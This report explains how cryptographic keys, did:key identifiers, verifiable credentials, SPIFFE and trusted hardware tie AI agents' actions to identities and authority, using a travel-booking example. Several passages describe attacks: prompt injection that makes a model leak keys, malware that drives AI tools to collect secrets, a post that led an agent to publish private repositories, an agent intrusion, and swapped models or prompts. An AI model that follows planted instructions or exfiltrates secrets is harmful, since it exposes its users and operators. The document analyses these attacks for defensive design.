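# What a credential proves about which AI agent acted: capability tokens and key-based identity

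## Agents, keys and the question a credential is meant to answer

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools or online services, such as booking a flight, approving an invoice or changing files on a server. Most agents today combine a language model with ordinary software. The software lists the available tools for the model, and the model produces a structured request to use one. The software then sends the request and returns the result to the model, which may produce another request. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (a standards body for online login), treats such an agent as a client application, like a web browser or a phone app. When an agent tries to book a flight, the airline's booking system receives a request over the network and has to accept or refuse it.

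Unlike older client programs, an agent works out which requests follow from the user's instruction. Pressing a "Buy" button leaves a fairly clear record of what the user wanted, but telling an agent to find a cheap week in Paris does not. South also points out that a service often cannot tell an agent from the user it acts for. Many agents run on the user's own login, or on a secret that several programs share. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are secret strings that a program sends with its requests.

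A credential is a secret or a piece of signed data that a party presents to support a claim about who it is or what it may do. Logins and API keys are both credentials. Cryptographic keys can give an agent its own credential, which a service can check without receiving the secret part.

### The parties to a trip

Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, give an example that includes most of the relevant parties. A user in Los Angeles asks Atlas, a coordinator agent, to arrange a holiday in Paris for two on a budget of $5,000. Atlas gives the flights to a second agent, Skyway, with a budget of $1,500. It gives hotels, restaurants and local transport to other agents, none of which needs to know the rest of the plan. Skyway searches for flights and, once the user has picked one, holds the seats with a booking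 service. The first round of permissions covers only holds, and the user grants permission to spend money after seeing the whole plan.

The user here is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Each agent also has an operator, the party that runs its software and holds or manages its keys. Atlas and Skyway may well have different operators. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) note in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that a user may request something the operator's policy forbids, and that an operator may offer tools a given user has no right to use.

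Atlas delegates part of its authority to Skyway. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes the same pattern in office work, where an orchestrating agent hands the review of a report to another agent with its own identity and credentials. What such a workflow can do depends on every party in it and on the actions the agents select.

The booking service sees very little of this. It receives a message from a program asking it to hold two seats for, say, $1,400, along with data that should justify the request.

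### Key pairs, signatures, hashes and tokens

A key pair consists of two mathematically linked values. The holder keeps the private key secret and can give the public key to anyone. In NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US government's specification for digital signatures, the private key makes a signature and the public key checks it. The approved algorithms make it infeasible for someone without the private key to produce a signature that passes the check.

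A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two different inputs that give the same hash, or an input that gives a hash chosen beforehand. The hash therefore works as a fingerprint of the data. If someone changes the price in Skyway's request from $1,400 to $2,400, the hash of the changed request won't match the original hash.

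Most signature schemes apply the private key to the hash of a message. Call the private key $sk$, the public key $pk$, the message $m$ and its hash $H(m)$. Skyway's software computes a signature

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(sk, H(m))$$

and sends $m$ and $\sigma$ to the booking service. The service hashes the message it received and computes $\mathrm{Verify}(pk, H(m), \sigma)$, which comes out as valid or invalid. A valid result means that someone used the private key belonging to $pk$ on exactly this message. The check takes a public key, a hash and a signature as its inputs. No person, company or program appears among them.

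For that reason NIST separates verification, which is the mathematics, from validation, which adds assurance about who owns the key pair, whether the owner really possesses the private key, and whether the public key is mathematically sound. Its example is blunt. Anyone can generate a key pair, sign a message and claim that the signer was the President of the United States, and the mathematics will go through. What is missing is a binding, a checkable link between the key and something else, such as a person, a program or a machine. The traditional binding is a certificate, in which an authority that the service already trusts signs a statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain owner. (Another approach, did:key, makes the encoded public key itself the identifier.)

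A second limit of signatures is that they don't protect against replay, according to the definition in NIST's *Glossary* of digital identity terms. Someone who copies a signed message can send it again tomorrow, and the signature will still verify. The usual remedy is challenge and response. As Subramanian and Sengupta describe it, the service sends the agent a random string, the agent signs it, and the service checks the result with the agent's public key. The service uses a new string each time, so an old response won't work if someone resends it.

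A token is a piece of data that a party presents with a request, usually after another party has issued it. A bearer token works for whoever holds it. NIST defines the related bearer assertion as one that its presenter can use by itself as proof of identity. Most credentials that agents hold today are bearer credentials, according to *Agent Authenticator* (2026), which describes them as secrets that someone can copy out of the system and that give access to far more than the task requires. An issuer can instead tie a token to a key and require proof of possession, a fresh signature showing that the presenter controls that key. In a draft scheme that Otsuka and colleagues describe, each signature covers the type of request, its address, the time and a one-off number, so a thief who has the token but not the key cannot use it. Some tokens also carry authority. A capability token names a resource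 and the actions allowed on it.

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its outgoing web requests so that a website can check that a request came from that agent and not from an impostor.

### Who is calling, may it do this, and who did it

Authentication establishes who is calling. NIST describes it as a process in which a claimant proves possession and control of something already bound to an account, such as a password or a key. Skyway authenticates when it signs the booking service's random string.

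Authorization determines whether the caller may do what it asks. Surapani and colleagues insist on separating it from authentication, and their review treats failures of the two as different faults. The booking service can verify that it is dealing with Skyway without establishing whether Skyway may hold seats for this user, at this price, today. South describes the service's central question in similar terms, as whether this agent is allowed to perform this action, for this party, at this time. When an agent acts for a user, the answer depends on two authentications. The service has to identify the agent, and someone has to identify the user and record what the user agreed to delegate.

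The distinction between authentication and authorization also explains how a cloakroom ticket works. The attendant hands over the coat without learning anybody's name, so authorization can happen with hardly any authentication.

Attribution means establishing which agent performed an action and which party was behind it. It usually comes later and falls to different people, such as a user who disputes a charge, an airline investigating fraud, or a court. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a design for agent identity in China, splits attribution into two links, one from the action to the agent and one from the agent to its principal. Signed requests can supply the first link. For the second, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose identity binding, which ties an agent or its actions to a legally recognised person or company. They compare it to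 licence plates, which can be traced to a driver through a registry without displaying the driver's name.

The link can be missing even when the victim can see the damage clearly. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The company detected and contained an attack by an autonomous agent, but had no standard way to find out from the traffic whose agent it was. In such an attack, the evidence is split between the service, which sees the agent's actions, and the company that supplies the model, whose logs point to an account.

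Signed records help with this, within limits. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) observes that a signature shows which key signed a record, but that an attacker who controls the machine where the agent runs can produce false records that pass every signature check.

### Which agent?

All three questions depend on "this agent" referring to one thing. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four levels of identity, and "Skyway" could refer to something at any of them.

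| Level | What it picks out | In the trip | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Trained weights, architecture and training history | The language model behind Skyway, which Atlas may use as well | Until retraining |
| Configured agent | A deployment with its standing instructions, persona and tools | Skyway, as its operator set it up | A session or a task |
| Running workload | One process or container on one machine | The copy of Skyway now serving this user | Often very short |
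| Delegated role | What a person or organisation has authorised it to do for them | Holding flights for this user, up to $1,500 | As long as the grant |

Otsuka and colleagues acknowledge that the delegated role differs from the others, because a model, a configured agent or a workload can each have one.

Suppose Skyway's operator runs a thousand copies of the agent, each for a different traveller. The copies share one model and one configuration, but each is a separate workload with its own delegated role. If one books the wrong flight, the traveller wants to know which copy acted and on whose budget, so knowing only that it was Skyway is of little use. If every copy holds the same private key, all their signatures verify against the same public key, and the booking service cannot use them to tell the copies apart. The operator can distinguish the copies by giving each process its own short-lived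 credential, which identifies the process but does not establish what the model inside it will do next.

Chan and colleagues use the term agent instance for a model and its supporting software running for one particular user, with its own history, tools and memory. They liken it to a process on a computer, which has its own number even when many processes run the same program. They distinguish between instances because two instances of the same model can have different users and behave differently, so a service may have grounds to block one and admit the other. They also warn that an instance is an abstraction, since one piece of hardware may handle requests for several instances in the same batch.

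One level can also change over time while another stays the same. Skyway may restart overnight, move to another server and return with a newer model. *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should survive such changes, and so distinguishes the logical agent from its current presence on some machine. *SoulAuth* (2026), a design for long-lived agents, can record that events before and after a move belong to the same identity, but it leaves open whether the memory, model and behaviour behind that identity are still the same. A booking service that trusted Skyway in March may be dealing with rather different software in June under the same name and key. Standards bodies have not settled this either. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a request for industry comments written for NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026)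 asked, among other questions, whether the data that make up an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task.

### From a valid signature to an authorised act

Skyway's request has arrived with a valid signature. According to *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026), a signature certifies only that the sender of the message knew a certain key. It takes six premises to get from there to the natural conclusion that Skyway asked for the seats and had the user's authority to do so.

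1. **The key named in the credential made the signature.** The private key that matches Skyway's public key signed the request to hold two seats.
2. **Only one agent could use that key.** No other agent or copy of Skyway, no employee of the operator and no thief could have produced the signature.
3. **That agent is the model, configuration and process that its operator claims it is.** The software behind the key is Skyway as its operator describes it, running where the operator says it runs.
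4. **Its authority came from someone entitled to give it, and nobody widened it on the way.** The user could commit the $5,000, Atlas received that authority from the user, and Skyway received no more from Atlas than Atlas had to give.
5. **The check covered this very action.** The service checked the credential against these seats at this price, at the moment of the request, and did not rely on a login from an hour earlier.
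6. **The action was what the principal wanted.** The user wanted these seats held.

The conclusion depends on all six premises, so small doubts add up. Someone who is 95% sure of each premise, given the ones before it, should be only about 74% sure that all six hold ($0.95^6 \approx 0.735$). The 95% figure is invented, and in practice some premises will be much more doubtful than others.

Premises 1 to 3 concern authentication, and premises 4 and 5 concern authorization. Premise 6 concerns a person's wishes, which the booking service cannot observe directly. An investigator looking into a disputed booking weeks later has to establish that the same premises were true when the booking was made, using whatever records the user, the two operators and the booking service have kept.

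## An identifier made from a public key

The first premise is that the key named in the credential made the signature. To test this, the booking service needs Skyway's public key and must be sure it has the right one. With a certificate, an authority vouches for the key. The did:key format needs no authority because it makes the agent's identifier from the public key itself. A did:key identifier is the simplest kind of decentralized identifier (DID), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) format for identifiers whose holders show control with a cryptographic key.

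### From 32 bytes to an identifier

Skyway's software first generates a key pair for Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme. The public key is only 32 bytes long. A code example in *WebCrypto Ed25519 raw format to multikey* (dlongley, 2024) prints one such key, which starts with the bytes 04 84 7d d9 and ends with 57 85 03 d1 in hexadecimal, where two characters stand for one byte.

Nothing in those 32 bytes shows what kind of key they are, so the software puts two more in front, ed 01, which makes 34. W3C's *Controlled Identifiers v1.0*, a 2025 standard, assigns the code ed to Ed25519 public keys. The 01 is there because the format spreads any number above 127 over more than one byte. Next, the software writes the 34 bytes in base58, an alphabet of digits and letters that leaves out 0, O, I and l because people mix them up. A "z" in front marks the text as base58, and "did:key:" goes in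 front of that:

$$\text{DID} = \texttt{did:key:z} \parallel \mathrm{base58}(\texttt{ed01} \parallel pk)$$

where $\parallel$ means "followed by". For a different key, W3C CCG's *did key spec*, the specification from W3C's Credentials Community Group, gives this result:

`did:key:z6MkhaXgBZDvotDkL5257faiztiGiC2QtKLGpbnnEGta2doK`

Every Ed25519 identifier starts with z6Mk, because the type bytes come first and fix the leading characters.

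To recover the public key, the booking service runs the same steps backwards. It strips the prefix, decodes the base58, reads the key type from the first two bytes, and checks that the remaining key is 32 bytes long. It can then expand the identifier into a DID document, a small structured file that lists keys and their permitted uses. A did:key document lists the same key for authentication, signing statements about others, exercising authority and passing authority on.

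The service does all of this on its own machine, without looking anything up. Two services that expand the same string get the same key, and no attacker can substitute another one on the way. But everything in the document was already in the string, so the service learns nothing new about Skyway by expanding it.

### What a fresh signature proves

Anyone can copy a public did:key, so Skyway also has to show that it can use the private key. In a challenge-response exchange, Skyway's software signs a message containing the service's random string $r$, and the service checks the signature with the public key it decoded from the identifier.

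Reusing $r$ would let an attacker replay an old answer. A predictable $r$ is nearly as bad, because an attacker who tricked Skyway into signing a few messages could collect the answers in advance. A random 128-bit $r$ has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible values, which is too many to collect answers for.

A random challenge doesn't stop a relay, though. A dishonest hotel site could ask the booking service for a challenge, pass it to Skyway as its own, and send Skyway's answer back to the booking service. The signed message should therefore also name the service it is for. Services often limit the message's age as well. W3C gives examples of one service that accepts authentications from the last five minutes and another that allows only 500 milliseconds.

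Premise 1 is about the request to hold two seats, but a signature over $r$ alone covers only the login. Skyway has to sign the request too, ideally with $r$ inside it. If that signature verifies, the service can conclude that someone able to use this private key signed this exact message after the service sent the challenge. That conclusion is very unlikely to be wrong as long as the signature scheme is sound and both sides' software works.

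The conclusion is also very narrow. It includes no name, owner or promise of good conduct, and it doesn't show that the key has only one user, since copies of Skyway that share a private key all pass. In *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)*, a draft standard for agents, Singla (2026) calls possession of the private key necessary and sufficient for claiming ownership of an identifier, so a thief who has the key can claim it too. W3C warns that a thief's signatures may look exactly like the owner's for the whole life of the key.

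### As many identifiers as anyone wants

Making a did:key only requires generating a key pair, which needs no permission and leaves no record. A laptop can make thousands in a second. This ease is partly deliberate. *Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs) v1.0*, the original W3C standard, describes a benefit of letting people and organisations keep a separate identifier for each role, which is that they become harder to trace from one service to another.

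The booking service's block on a did:key therefore works only until the blocked party makes a new one. A limit of one free hold per identifier fails too, because one party can make many identifiers. A clean record is also weak evidence, since an identifier with no complaints may be ten seconds old. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) assumes in its threat model that attackers can register valid DIDs at negligible cost. Security researchers call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack.

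Charging for identifiers helps a little against fake agents. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a design that registers each agent on a blockchain, estimates that each registration costs $0.88, so a thousand fake agents would cost $880. *NostrAgent* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) tests a scheme in which agents vouch for one another and each identity costs 1,000 satoshis (0.00001 bitcoin). Five fake agents vouching for each other reached a trust score of 0.48 out of 1, for 5,000 satoshis in total, and twenty reached 0.998. The paper describes the scheme as only a deterrent. The fee would do little to deter an attacker who expects to gain more than a few dollars.

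### Whom the service has to trust

did:key is one of more than 200 DID methods, by the count in ToIP's *2025-09-16 Meeting Notes* (2025), from an industry group on digital trust. The notes sort them into web-based, ephemeral and fully decentralized methods, and record an effort to recommend a few of them. W3C's *DRAFT DID Methods Working Group Charter* lists did:key and did:web among the candidates for standardisation, but in February 2026 the proposal was still waiting for a volunteer to co-chair the group, according to Sporny (2026), an editor of the DID standard.

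For the booking service, the most important difference between the methods is whom it has to trust to link a name to a key.

A did:web name contains a web domain. For `did:web:skyway.example`, the service fetches a file from that domain and reads the key in it. The social network Bluesky uses did:plc, which derives the name from a hash of the identity's first record. A directory server logs later changes, each signed with a key that the log already authorises. A ledger-based DID keeps its record on a blockchain, a log that many computers maintain together.

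Two of the alternatives, X.509 certificates and SPIFFE, aren't DIDs. X.509 certificates are the kind that secure websites. SPIFFE is a system for naming software inside a company's infrastructure. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski, 2026) describes how an issuing server gives each workload a short-lived certificate that ties the workload's key to a SPIFFE identifier.

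| Identifier | Where the service finds the key | Whom it trusts for the link | New key under the same name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| did:key | In the identifier | Nobody | No |
| did:web | In a file on the named domain | Whoever controls the domain and its server, and the authorities that certify the connection | Yes |
| did:plc | In a directory's log of signed changes | The directory, to show the latest entry | Yes |
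| Ledger-based DID | In a record on a blockchain | The parties that maintain the ledger, and the node that reads it for the service | Usually |
| X.509 certificate | In the certificate | The certificate authority | Yes, with a new certificate |
| SPIFFE identifier | In a short-lived certificate | Whoever runs the issuing server | Yes, automatically |

The table's answer for did:key is "nobody" because the name is the key, so no one has to be trusted to link the two. But the name doesn't contain the word "Skyway", and someone still has to connect it to a company that an unhappy traveller could write to. The same is true of identifiers on a ledger. Budzyn and colleagues use a blockchain to distribute keys and identities, but state that it is not the root of trust.

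With the other methods, premise 1 can fail before anyone checks a signature, because the service may have fetched the wrong key. An attacker who takes over Skyway's domain can publish a different key there. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026), a different protocol from Singla's draft of the same name, has each agent sign its own identity document so that a forgery fails the check. This protects a service that already has Skyway's key. But a service dealing with Skyway for the first time would take the key from the attacker's document and use it to check the attacker's signature, so the forgery would pass.

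### Adding an issuer's statement

A verifiable credential can supply the missing name. It is an issuer's signed statement about the holder of an identifier. For example, a travel-industry register might sign a statement that a particular did:key belongs to an agent run by Skyway Travel Ltd, valid until 31 March. Skyway keeps the credential and shows it to any service that asks, even when the register is offline.

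Xu and colleagues describe how a service checks an agent's credentials. The service sends the agent a fresh random string. The agent puts its credentials and the string in a presentation and signs it with its private key. The service then looks up the agent's public key, verifies the signature and compares the string with the one it sent. It also verifies each issuer's signature, confirms that the issuer is on its trusted list, and checks that the credential is about this agent and has not expired. A thief who copies only the credential cannot pass these checks, because signing the presentation requires the agent's private key.

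The credential's value now depends on that list of trusted issuers. The signature shows that the register made the statement, but the service has to decide for itself whether the register checks companies properly before signing. If Skyway issued the credential to itself, the signature would be just as valid, but the service would have only Skyway's word that the statement was true.

It can also be unclear what the statement refers to. W3C gives the example of a school that uses one identifier for "the teacher of Intro to Computer Science", which could mean a particular person or whoever holds the post this year. The difference becomes serious when somebody uses the identifier to report a criminal conviction. Similarly, a credential for Skyway might refer to the software that the register examined in March or to whatever runs under that key in June.

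### Blockchains and circular trust

Prakash rejects DIDs as a basis for agent identity. He argues that most DID methods need a blockchain, which brings delays and outages, and that trust in DIDs is circular. A DID is self-asserted, so a verifier needs some outside reason to believe it, which brings back the reliance on central authorities.

The complaint about blockchains applies to some designs, but not to did:key, which needs no lookup, or did:web, which needs an ordinary web request. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, registering an agent took about 15 seconds and authenticating one about 6.5, with most of that time spent waiting for the blockchain. Prakash's own protocol uses a near-copy of did:key for short-lived helper agents. Their identifiers begin with `aip:key:ed25519:` and continue with the same kind of z6Mk string. Like did:key identifiers, they can't change their key.

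The charge of circularity is entirely correct for did:key. Skyway's identifier proves only that Skyway holds the key it contains. The service also needs a fact from another source, such as an issuer it already trusts, a domain it knows, or a key that someone handed over in person. Singla's draft accounts for this by letting a principal use did:key for the lowest security tier but requiring did:web for sensitive operations, which gives the registry something outside the identifier to base its trust on. Prakash's `aip:key` identifiers have the same limitation as did:key, because he moves the need for outside trust to the root of the delegation chain without removing it.

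A service can still use a bare key to recognize a returning agent. If an agent has made forty bookings under one did:key and paid for all of them, the service has its own reason to accept the forty-first, even if it never learns who is behind the key. That reason lasts as long as the agent keeps the same key.

### Replacing a key

Keys leak, and careful operators also replace them on a schedule. But the key in a did:key can't be replaced, and the identifier can't be deactivated. A new key makes a new identifier, and there is no registry where an operator could announce that the old one is no longer safe. Skyway's operator would have to warn every service separately and hope that each keeps a block list. MATTR's *Create a DID:key*, documentation from a vendor of credential software, tells issuers that use a did:key to revoke and reissue every credential they have signed whenever they change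 the key.

For these reasons, W3C CCG strongly discourages using did:key for interactions that last weeks or months, and recommends it for long-lived uses only where hardware isolates the private key very reliably. It is better suited to a copy of Skyway that runs for ten minutes. The operator can give that copy a fresh key and discard the key when the process ends.

AgentDID avoids this problem by using two keys for the jobs that did:key gives to one. The agent's controller, the party that sets it up, creates an administrative key and an operational key and lists both in a DID document on the blockchain. The agent logs in and signs with the operational key, and only the administrative key can change the document. If someone steals the operational key from the running agent, the controller uses the administrative key to replace it, and the agent keeps its identifier and credentials. A thief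 who gets the administrative key can replace the operational key too, and so take over the identifier and its credentials. The security proof of Xu and colleagues assumes that the controller and the issuers behave correctly and that a lookup returns the right key, so it gives little assurance to a service that doubts any of these.

Other designs use each key to authorize the next. In Singla's draft, the owner uses the old key to sign the record that introduces its replacement. If that were the only rule, a thief who held the current key could also replace it.

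NostrAgent closes this hole with a technique called pre-rotation. It runs on Nostr, a network of independent relay servers that store and forward signed messages. When the operator publishes the first public key $pk_1$, it has already generated a second pair and publishes the hash of the second public key:

$$c = \mathrm{SHA256}(pk_2)$$

SHA256 is a standard hash function, so $c$ does not reveal $pk_2$. To change keys, the operator publishes $pk_2$ and a signature, made with the new private key, over a hash of the old key, the new key and the time. Verifiers accept the change only if the hash of the new key equals $c$. A thief who has the first private key can sign messages but cannot take over the identity, because no key the thief generates will hash to $c$.

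In Larsen and Moghaddam's tests on local servers, a change of key took 236 milliseconds, and verifiers rejected every competing attempt. The design has costs, however:

- Permissions that the agent signed with the old key become invalid, and the operator has to issue them again. (The description of the mechanism promises that they survive, but the failure tests found otherwise.)
- The old key keeps working for a grace period, an hour by default, so that the news can reach all relays. During that hour the thief's signatures still verify.
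- The relays don't compare notes. Someone holding the key can publish one version of events to some relays and a different version to others, and nobody will necessarily notice.
- An attacker who steals both private keys at once has the identity for good.

KERI, an older system and the source of NostrAgent's pre-rotation, uses independent witnesses to detect conflicting versions. These witnesses are extra infrastructure that someone has to run and verifiers have to trust.

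Replacing a key also makes an investigator's work harder. Suppose Skyway's operator revokes a key in June, and a signed booking dated May turns up in July. The signer supplies the date, so a thief who had the key could have backdated the booking. According to W3C, old signatures remain valid only if an investigator can reliably establish when they were made and which keys were valid at that time. Otherwise, the safe course is to judge every signature by the identifier's current state, which would also reject the bookings Skyway really made in May.

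### When a signature algorithm is retired

A broken signature algorithm affects every identifier that uses it, whereas a stolen key affects only one. If someone found a practical way to forge Ed25519 signatures from the public key, an attacker could sign in the name of any z6Mk identifier using only the identifier string, and premise 1 would fail for all of them.

A did:web name could survive such a break, because the operator can put a new kind of key in the file. A did:key identifier includes the key's type, so every agent that uses one would need a new identifier, and every credential, permission list and log entry that mentions the old one would need a replacement or a note. The old key could sign a statement that names the new identifier, but the statement would be reliable only if the agent could prove that it was signed before forgeries became possible. NostrAgent's stored hash would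 cause another problem, because it commits the operator to a next key of the same type.

Operators usually get years of warning before a standards body withdraws an algorithm, but they may get less if a mathematical weakness is discovered suddenly. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, announced that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. It named no algorithm, so it gives no reason to single out Ed25519.

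A more familiar reason for change is the prospect of large quantum computers, which would break elliptic-curve signatures in general. Signatures in ML-DSA, one of the new standards meant to replace them, take 2,420 to 4,627 bytes, against 64 for a common elliptic-curve scheme, as Budzyn and colleagues report. The public keys are also larger. The smallest ML-DSA key is 1,312 bytes, and a did:key made from it would be about 1,800 characters long instead of 56. An identifier that holds only a hash of the key, as Singla's does, would stay short. The agent would then send the full key with its signature, and the service would hash the key and compare the result with the identifier.

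## Tying a key to a model, a configuration and a running process

Premise 2 is that only one agent could use Skyway's private key, and premise 3 is that this agent is the software its operator describes. A valid signature is not evidence for either premise. Both depend on where the operator keeps the key and what else the operator has tied to it.

### Where the operator keeps the key

The worst place for a key is the model's context, the text the model reads before each response. A model can copy anything in its context into its output, and instructions planted in a web page may cause it to do so (prompt injection). The context also passes through the company that serves the model and often ends up in the operator's logs. Anyone who can read the output, the traffic or the logs could therefore have made a signature attributed to that key.

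A key in a file stays out of the context until the agent opens the file, but any other program running under the same user account can read it. *Agent Authenticator* describes a 2025 attack in which malicious versions of the build tool Nx collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, partly by starting already installed AI tools and having them search for secrets. Some operators publish their secrets by accident. A survey of public code on GitHub found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools, and 2,117 of them were valid.

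An operator can instead give the key to a separate signing process, often called a wallet. The agent sends the wallet a request, and the wallet checks it against a policy and either signs or refuses. Subramanian and Sengupta recommend that the wallet accept only a fixed set of request types, none of which returns the key. They also recommend making every refusal look the same, because an attacker could otherwise work out the policy by trial and error. A signature can also leak if it comes back through the model's context, so their wallet can send it straight to the service and tell the agent only whether it passed.

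A security chip can generate the key and sign with it internally, so that even an administrator can't copy it. But the chip still signs what the machine's software passes to it, and most desktop operating systems can't prove which process sent the request.

| Where the key is | Who could copy it | Who could have caused a signature |
|---|---|---|
| Model's context | Anyone who sees the context, the output or the logs | The same people, from any machine |
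| File | Any program with the user's permissions, and anyone with a backup | The same programs and people, from any machine |
| Separate signer | Administrators of the signer's machine | Those administrators, and any program the signer accepts requests from, within its policy |
| Hardware | Nobody, unless they break the chip | Any program that can reach the chip through the machine's software |

Suppose Skyway's wallet will sign flight holds of up to $1,500. An attacker who takes control of Skyway can't get the key, but can have Skyway request a $1,400 hold on the wrong flight. The request is within the policy, so the wallet signs it, and the booking service receives a valid signature. Keeping the key from the attacker is a large improvement in security because it prevents months of misuse elsewhere, but the signature does little to show who chose this flight.

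### The Agent Authenticator

*Agent Authenticator*, a proposal from November 2026, combines the signer and the hardware. It is based on the passkey, a key pair that a phone or laptop keeps for one website. With a passkey, the browser determines which site the signature is for, so a fake site can't trick the user into signing in to the real one. In the proposal, the software that launches the agent does this by reading the service's address from the live connection, and the model can't supply a different one. This would stop the dishonest hotel site that passes on a booking service's challenge, because Skyway's answer would name the hotel site.

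The authenticator runs as a background program with its own privileges and keeps a separate key for each pair of agent and service. Before it signs, it checks that a person has approved this kind of action for this agent, and for risky actions it asks that person again. The signature covers the service's address, its challenge, the action, a hash of the approval and a counter. It also covers an assurance level:

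- Level 0 is for keys that software holds.
- Level 1 is for keys in the operating system's key store, without isolation by hardware.
- Level 2 is for keys in dedicated hardware on a machine whose other software is not isolated.
- Level 3 is for keys in hardware that also isolates the agent's code and measures the software that runs it.

A service could require level 2 and human approval for publishing software without understanding each manufacturer's format. Reporting only a level also gives services less detail for tracking a machine from one service to another.

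On a laptop, the authenticator signs only for processes that it launched, which it identifies by their ancestry. This is an ordinary software check that an administrator can defeat. It may also accept too many processes, since the proposal counts everything the agent starts as part of the agent, probably including a malicious installation script.

Nobody has built a full version yet, so there are no measurements. By the paper's estimate, the design would have blocked three of five real incidents and contained the other two. In one of the contained cases, a malicious post led an agent to publish the contents of private code repositories. With the authenticator, the agent could still have misused any repository its owner had approved.

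### One key and several possible signers

Suppose $n$ agents can use the same private key, and before looking at the signature an investigator gives agent $i$ a probability $p_i$ of having sent the request. Each of them would have produced a valid signature, so the check has a probability of 1 of succeeding whichever one it was. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(i \mid \text{valid}) = \frac{p_i \cdot 1}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j \cdot 1} = p_i$$

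because the $p_j$ add up to 1. The signature rules out everyone without the key and leaves the $n$ holders exactly as likely as they were. If a thousand copies of Skyway share a key, there are a thousand candidates for every signed act. For two acts that different copies may have performed, there are a million combinations. People count as well. Three employees who can reach the signer bring the number of candidates to 1,003.

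A counter can expose some copies. *Agent Authenticator* requires the number in each signature to be higher than the last one the service received. If someone clones an agent whose counter stands at 41, both copies will produce a signature numbered 42. The service accepts whichever arrives first and revokes the key when the other arrives. The repeated number shows that a clone exists but not which copy is the original. If both copies send their requests through one signer, the signer numbers them 42 and 43, and the service doesn't detect the clone.

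Sub-agents cause a similar problem. Skyway may start a helper to compare fares and let it sign with Skyway's key. The booking service's log will then show that Skyway held the seats, but nobody can tell from the signature whether Skyway or the helper picked the flight. The only remedy is to give the helper its own key, which *Agent Authenticator* requires when one agent hands a task to another.

With a single copy and a single key, premise 2 is well supported, but premise 3 can still fail. The operator, or someone who has broken into its systems, can replace the model or rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions) without changing the key or certificate. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) tested model swaps, tampered tools and rewritten prompts on simulated agents from different organisations. It tried each attack in five variations, three times each, on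 five models. Without a check on what was running, the system stopped none of the model swaps, 81% of the attempts with a tampered tool and 27% of those with a rewritten prompt, the last only because the model itself refused to comply. When the system compared the model, tool and prompt with approved versions before each run, it stopped all three attacks every time.

### Evidence about the software behind the key

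Several techniques tie a key to the software that uses it. They measure different things, and they move the service's trust to different parties.

| Technique | What it measures | Whom the service has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | Properties of the process, such as its program files | The operator's issuing server and each machine's operating system |
| Trusted hardware | Software loaded into a protected part of the machine | The chip maker and the authors of the measured software |
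| Configuration hash | The system prompt, the tool list or the declared model | Whoever computes the hash of the running configuration |
| Proof of execution | The program that ran | The proof system, and the provider of any model the program calls |
| Weights derived from the key | The weights used in each step | The proof system and the blockchain that checks it |

### SPIFFE and the running process

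SPIFFE, the naming system for software inside a company's infrastructure, usually comes with a program called SPIRE that issues the credentials. *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) describes two checks that SPIRE makes. First, a small SPIRE program on each machine proves to a central server which machine it is on. Then, when a process on that machine requests a credential, the SPIRE program queries the operating system, or the software that manages containers, to identify the process. SPIRE is designed so that the process doesn't need a password, because the operator would have to find a safe place to store it.

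Otsuka and colleagues list the properties that SPIRE can check, including the user account, the service account and the digest of the container image, which is a hash of the packaged program files. If these match an entry that the operator has registered, the process gets a certificate with the name in that entry. A rogue process on the same machine runs from different files, so it gets no certificate. But a thousand copies of Skyway that match one entry all get the same name, so an operator who wants to tell them apart by name has to register a property that differs between them.

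The image digest covers only what is in the image. If Skyway's software loads its system prompt from a database and calls a model hosted by another company, the prompt and the model can both change without affecting the digest. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) warns that an agent can present a valid DID and a correctly issued SPIFFE credential while running a compromised model.

The main drawback is the infrastructure required. Prakash reports that Uber, Stripe and Netflix use SPIFFE in production, but he considers it a poor fit for agents. It needs dedicated servers, and he argues that issuing a certificate takes too long for agents that exist only briefly. *Federating Trust Perimeters* describes SPIRE as made for short-lived programs. This seems to contradict Prakash, though a program that runs for ten minutes is a rather different case from a helper that runs for two seconds. South raises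 the more basic difficulty that the method relies on knowing and controlling the machines. An airline's booking service doesn't control Skyway's machines, so it can check the certificate but has to take the operator's word for everything SPIRE examined.

### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a machine that the operating system, and even the machine's owner, can't read or alter. When software loads into it, the hardware computes a hash of the software, called the measurement. The hardware can then sign a report containing the measurement, using a key that the manufacturer vouches for. To tie Skyway's key to the measurement, the protected software generates the key pair and has the hardware include a hash of the public key in the report. A service that checks the report can confirm that software with this measurement created the key. If that software never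 gives out the private key, only that software can sign with it.

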